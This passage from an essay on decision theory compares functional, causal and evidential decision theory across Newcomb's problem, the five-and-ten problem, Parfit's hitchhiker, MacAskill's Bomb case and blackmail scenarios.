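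value of one-boxing = 1/3 × $990,000 + 2/3 × $500,000 ≈ $663,000

value of two-boxing = 1/3 × $11,000 + 2/3 × $501,000 ≈ $338,000.

Two-boxing is better only if the agent is less than about 0.2% confident that the past and the laws determine its act. A causal theorist who adopts Kment's theory to avoid losing $1 to Billie must therefore one-box too, unless she is almost certain that determinism is false.

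## Agents whose decision procedure is known

If an agent is a computer program, a predictor with a copy can run it to find out what the agent will do. When the program is deterministic, its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 71 and 12. The computer might break down, or its owner might have installed different software, but it is logically impossible for this program, given the same input, to choose any of the options it rejects.

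Functional decision theory (FDT) accepts this and asks the agent to suppose the impossible anyway.

### FDT in Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The agent's body carries out this output. A predictor with a good model of the agent also computes the function, or something close to it. With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent reasons as follows:

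1. It finds everything in its picture of the world that depends on the function's output. In Newcomb's problem, this includes its own movements and the predictor's forecast.
2. It supposes that the function outputs "one-box" and changes all of these things to match. It now takes one box, and the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so this output is worth $990,000.
3. It supposes that the function outputs "two-box" and makes the matching changes. The opaque box is now only 1% likely to be full, so this output is worth $11,000.
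4. It outputs "one-box", because that is worth more.

EDT gives the same figures, but FDT's method is closer to CDT's. Both CDT and FDT set one variable directly and recompute only what depends on it. CDT sets the physical act, which has no effect on the forecast, while FDT sets the output of the function, which both the act and the forecast depend on.

FDT differs from EDT in the smoking lesion case. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, the same stakes as in Newcomb's problem. But the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent holds the lesion fixed when it supposes a different output of its decision procedure.

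| | Does supposing a different choice change the forecast? | Does it change the chance of a lesion? | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Yes | Yes | One-box, don't smoke |
| CDT | No | No | Two-box, smoke |
| FDT | Yes | No | One-box, smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a CDT agent should see a difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. If it could bind itself to one-box before the predictor studied it, it would, because this would cause a more favorable prediction. It would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because that wouldn't protect it from cancer.

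They call the relation between the function and the forecast "subjunctive dependence". Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. If both happen to be pink, their colors do not depend on each other in this way, and the Tokyo calculator would still have been pink if the Paris one had been green.

FDT also avoids dividing by the agent's credence in its own choice, which made EDT fail for an agent certain of what it would do. An agent that follows FDT can be practically certain that it will one-box, and therefore 99% sure that the opaque box is full. It still prefers one box to taking the extra $1,000 as well, because when it supposes that it two-boxes, it also supposes that the forecast is different.

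### Supposing the impossible

If the function outputs "one-box" on a given input, it does so in every possible world. Any statement about what would happen if it output "two-box" on that input is therefore a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose supposition is logically impossible. On Stalnaker's account, every counterpossible is automatically true, so the agent cannot use such statements to compare two-boxing with one-boxing.

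In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises the same problem by comparison with mathematical proofs. Mathematicians sometimes suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept everything that follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing a "two-box" output would imply that the opaque box was empty, that it was full, and that it contained a round square.

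The agent can't avoid the problem by imagining that it uses a different function. The predictor modelled the function the agent really uses, so the forecast would stay the same. To change the forecast, the agent would also have to imagine the predictor's model of that function giving the wrong output, which is the same impossible supposition.

Schwarz wonders why the agent can't instead suppose that it is *the kind of agent* who two-boxes, which is logically possible. This works well enough in Newcomb's problem if the predictor would have noticed the difference. But we also need to know what else would be different about such an agent. In the smoking lesion problem, the kind of person who doesn't smoke is less likely to have the lesion, so if we let the lesion vary too, we get EDT's advice not to smoke.

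Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already reason sensibly about mathematical falsehoods. For example, mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Their formula assumes that the agent already has a graph of what depends on the function's output, and they admit that nobody knows how to construct such graphs in general. jessicata (2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the difficulty is philosophical too. In her view, FDT is ill-defined because there is no fact about what would follow if a program returned something it doesn't return.

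The twin prime example supports supposing an output that the agent hasn't yet ruled out, but not one that it knows to be impossible. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the conjecture were false because nobody has proved it true. It's much harder to reason about what would follow if 7 were even. Schwarz adds that basic arithmetic may entail that the agent's supposition is false, in which case an agent that remains certain of basic arithmetic will have incoherent probabilities.

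### The five-and-ten problem

This can cause trouble even without a predictor. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, discusses an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own program, and it knows that it will get whatever it takes. The program looks for a proof that "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one within a time limit, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

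It may seem that no such proof could exist. But consider this statement, which we can call S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So the second half of S is true if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent can now reason about its own program:

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for the program to find.
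2. The program then finds a proof that favors the $5, so it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has such a proof, S is true.

A system of arithmetic that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. This is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. A version of it applies to proofs of limited length, so if the time limit is long enough, the agent proves S and takes the $5.

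The agent proved S, and S is true because the agent does take the $5. But the second half of S is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it is no reason to leave the $10 behind. The agent needed to know what it would have got by taking the $10.

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose a program cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. When two copies meet, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and they cooperate. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a variant that looks for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time. It cooperates with itself and defects against a program that always defects. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could have earned more by defecting.

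In the best known of several suggested repairs for the five-and-ten problem, the agent first searches for a proof that it *won't* take some option, and takes that option if it finds one. It treats proofs about its own behavior the way Bob treats forecasts. Suppose S had a proof. The agent knows that taking the $10 pays $10, so in a few more steps it could prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and it would have proved something false. If its logic is sound, this can't happen, so the agent finds no proof of S and takes the $10, provided that the first search allows slightly longer proofs than the second.

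This rule can cause other problems. In Demski's "Troll Bridge" example, an agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and nothing if it stays where it is. If the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent loses 10. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing would destroy the bridge. It would then cross only if the rule forced it to, which would require a proof that it won't cross. Crossing after such a proof would show that its logic was inconsistent, so the troll would destroy the bridge. The claim that crossing would destroy the bridge is therefore true if the agent can prove it, and by Löb's theorem this means the agent can prove it. The agent then stays where it is, even if its logic is consistent and the bridge is safe.

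Another repair makes the agent occasionally take each option at random, so it can never rule one out. But, as with slips of the hand, a random act may have different results from a deliberate one. A third repair replaces proofs with probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or refuted. The agent can then be unsure of its own output, but it may still poorly estimate the results of an option it is almost sure to reject.

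These repairs fit the suggestion that "could" means "not yet settled by my own computation". On this view, the agent could take the $10 as long as its own reasoning hasn't established that it won't. As on Pereboom's account of deliberation, a predictor's knowledge doesn't remove the option. The view also resembles Salamon's account of "could" as a label for the acts that a program evaluates, except that the label stops applying once the agent's reasoning has ruled an act out.

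The suggestion explains how an agent can coherently consider a logically impossible option, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will consider that option correctly. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's choice is still unsettled when the agent starts looking for proofs, and the misleading proof settles it. The agent needs to work out what each option would lead to without relying on facts about which one it will choose.

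### Pragmatic FDT

A variant called pragmatic FDT tries to keep most of FDT's advice without a theory of impossible suppositions. An agent that follows it takes four steps:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and how much it can expect from following that recommendation.
2. It looks for processes elsewhere in the world that probably match its own decision procedure.
3. For each match, it works out the best way to decide if the other process will decide in a matching way, allowing for the chance that the match isn't genuine.
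4. It adopts the best of these if it beats CDT's recommendation. Otherwise, it follows CDT.

In pragmatic FDT, two processes match if there is a rule for translating the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other. The philosopher William MacAskill had objected that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagined a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it does the same arithmetic seems to depend on what the minus sign means. Under pragmatic FDT, the two calculators match whatever the sign means, because anyone who knows what one shows can work out what the other shows.

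The agent can test for a match by comparing two programs' code, or by feeding both a wide range of inputs and looking for one on which they disagree. It can also use randomized trials to check whether a predictor's record depends on some trait that is only correlated with one-boxing. A partial match may be enough. For example, two thermostats with no parts in common can both turn on the heating below 18°C.

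The theory's advice in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how the predictor works:

| Basis of the forecast | Can the agent use a match? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | No, its choice of procedure doesn't affect its nationality | Two-box |
| A gene that goes with two-boxing | No, its choice of procedure doesn't affect its genes | Two-box |
| A shrewd person's impression | Sometimes, but the impression is usually too crude | Usually two-box |
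| A simulation of the agent | Yes, the simulation runs the same procedure | One-box |
| A simulation that the agent can recognize from inside | Yes | One-box if simulated, two-box if real |

The predictor that uses nationality is like the one in Sjölander's example that uses only age. If it fills the box for Scots because they have usually one-boxed, a Scot who takes both boxes will still find the million. If the Scots realize this, they will start to two-box, and its predictions about them will become unreliable.

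MacAskill finds it implausible that, as we make the predictor more sophisticated, a theory like FDT must at some point suddenly switch from two-boxing to one-boxing. Defenders of the pragmatic version can answer that the recommendation changes when the way the agent decides starts to affect the forecast, which is a good reason for it to change.

The recommendation about the shrewd person is harder to defend. Suppose the agent would otherwise expect an empty box, and let q be the probability that her impression of the agent matches its decision procedure. One-boxing is then worth about q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing about $1,000, so one-boxing is better if q is more than 0.1%. Almost any shrewd judge of character would meet that standard. The theory can still recommend two-boxing if the agent considers only matches that are *likely* to be genuine, but then the agent ignores a 1% chance of a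 match, which has an expected value of $10,000, and someone has to choose the threshold for "likely".

The theory also fails if a predictor targets its method directly, for example by rewarding the agent for choosing its second-best option. It doesn't help the agent find a match either, and an agent that overlooks one will follow CDT.

### Predictions about situations that may never arise

In the standard Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts what the agent will do in a situation the agent actually faces, whereas a counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The counterfactual predictor's forecast often determines whether that situation arises.

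Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When the agent sees that both are full, CDT recommends taking both. So does EDT, since the agent's choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there. FDT recommends taking only the second box.

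To make her forecast, the predictor has to work out what the agent's program does with the input "both boxes are full" before she has filled them. If she never makes mistakes, there are only two possibilities:

| What the program does when it sees two full boxes | What the predictor does | What the agent really sees | What the agent gets if it takes all the money it sees, except as the program requires |
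|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the second box | Fills it | Two full boxes | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | Leaves it empty | One full box and one empty box | $1,000 |

No agent in either row sees two full boxes and takes both. The forecast about an agent in the second row is still correct, but it is about something that never happens to that agent. If an agent sees two full boxes and takes both, either the predictor has made a mistake or the agent is part of her test.

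That second possibility matters to CDT as well. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that an agent who may be the simulation has a causal reason to one-box. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the simulation, and it cares how much money the real agent gets. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so CDT values one-boxing more highly by

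0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This doesn't justify FDT in every case, because a predictor might analyze a program without running it, and a selfish agent might not care about its real counterpart.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she expects it to pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once it has reached the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. If we treat death as a loss of $1,000,000, an agent that would pay can expect to lose

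0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

while an agent that wouldn't pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this difference comes from how the cases are described, since paying someone who saved your life also seems morally right. They argue that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to one-box if they knew about the transparent boxes in advance. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, because seeing the million would lead it to take both boxes, and the predictor would foresee this.

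It's less clear that FDT would recommend paying to a real hitchhiker. Another commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* objects that a human driver doesn't run the hitchhiker's algorithm, and only notices cues that correlate with honesty, such as facial expressions. If the hitchhiker can't control these cues by deciding to pay, the driver is more like the lesion than a simulation.

### Bomb

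MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but if the predictor forecast that the agent would take Right, she put a bomb in Left that will kill anyone who takes that box. In a note, she tells the agent that she forecast Right and put the bomb in Left. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion forecasts, and the agent will never face a choice like this again. FDT recommends taking Left.

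If the predictor wrote the note before making any forecast, it can't reveal where the bomb is. She could make the note informative by first predicting what the agent would do after reading it. If she predicts Right, she plants the bomb and leaves the note. If she predicts Left, she does neither. An agent disposed to take Left will then almost never see the note, and an agent disposed to take Right will always see it and pay $100.

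*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT. Its title summarizes the idea that if the agent would take Left after reading the note, an accurate predictor won't leave the note. A correspondent quoted there thinks that FDT is really a way to describe problems with very good predictors correctly, and that ordinary game theory would then give the right answers.

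But the predictor can be wrong, so the agent might really see the note. Suppose that a trillion trillion agents of each kind face the predictor. Those disposed to take Right lose $100 each. Those disposed to take Left lose nothing, except for about one, who dies. Before the forecast, Left is the better disposition unless the agent values its life at more than

$100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶.

An agent that reads such a note in real life should probably suspect a prank. Even if only one such note in a billion is a prank, a prank is far more likely than a mistake by the predictor. MacAskill rules out a prank by making the agent certain that the note is true. This makes the objection stronger, but our intuitions are then about a situation unlike any we could be in.

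### Judging the act or the policy

Defenders of FDT say that we should judge an agent's policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and not just its act. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies directly. loops (2026), in *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, shows how this can differ from choosing acts. A thousand identical agents can each pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million. If the agents are deterministic and can't tell themselves apart, either all of them volunteer or none do, so none should. But if they have serial numbers, the policy "volunteer only if you are number 1" is worth about $999,000 to an agent that doesn't yet know its number, even though number 1 pays $1 and gets nothing. loops thinks the version of FDT that chooses acts would probably never volunteer, because agents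 with different numbers have different observations.

The policy defence is also a familiar argument for refusing to pay extortionists. Suppose criminals can encrypt a company's data but lose money if it doesn't pay, so they attack only companies they expect to pay. They rarely attack a company that would never pay. If they misjudge it, refusing is expensive, but its policy of refusing has saved it from many other attacks. By the same reasoning, the agent who takes Left and dies followed a sensible policy and was unlucky.

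Schwarz thinks this gets the question wrong. He imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a ruinous secret. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and nobody will ever blackmail this person again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this person is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

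MacAskill supports the same judgement with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent that is certain what each option will bring should choose the one that brings it the most. The agent in Bomb knows that Left means death and Right costs $100, so it should take Right. The principle is very plausible, but an agent that follows it can miss out on favorable bets. Suppose a predictor has a bet on a fair coin that pays the agent $2 if it wins and costs it $1 if it loses. She can't make the agent pay, so she offers the bet only to agents she expects to pay if they lose. An agent that follows the principle would keep its dollar after losing. She foresees this and doesn't offer the bet, so the agent misses an average gain of 50 cents.

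Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that followers of FDT end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom we compare. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do better. If we include everyone the blackmailer might have approached, followers of FDT may do better, but only in some environments, because in others someone might give worse options to people just because they follow FDT.

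*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* calls problems of that kind unfair, because they reward or punish agents for their decision theory rather than for what they would do. The article suggests that such problems cancel out, because for every one that rewards following CDT, we can invent another that rewards following FDT. But real environments needn't contain equal numbers of each.

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a follower of FDT does worse than a follower of CDT, although nobody punishes him for following FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, even though he will be miserable. A follower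 of CDT in his position would stay childless and be happier. The policy defence is weaker here than in Bomb, because the man's own disposition had no influence on whether he was born.

Schwarz thinks a better way to build agents that resist blackmail and cooperate with each other is to change what they care about. A proud person may prefer ruin to giving in, in which case refusing is the rational choice under CDT. If two prisoners care about each other's sentences as much as their own, staying silent is never worse for either of them and is sometimes better. Changing what agents care about wouldn't help with the transparent boxes, where an agent that wants only money would still take both under CDT, but Schwarz thinks such cases practically never occur.

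Some of this disagreement may be about two different questions. One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* says that CDT is meant to identify the most rational act in a particular situation, and FDT the most rational algorithm across all situations. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division. They point out that, by CDT's own standard, an agent should stop using CDT before future predictors study it, and they doubt that such a theory can be the right account of rationality. James Joyce, among others, accepts that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. But an agent that has already read the note in Bomb can no longer affect the forecast. Following the best policy means taking Left, even though the agent will survive only if it takes Right.
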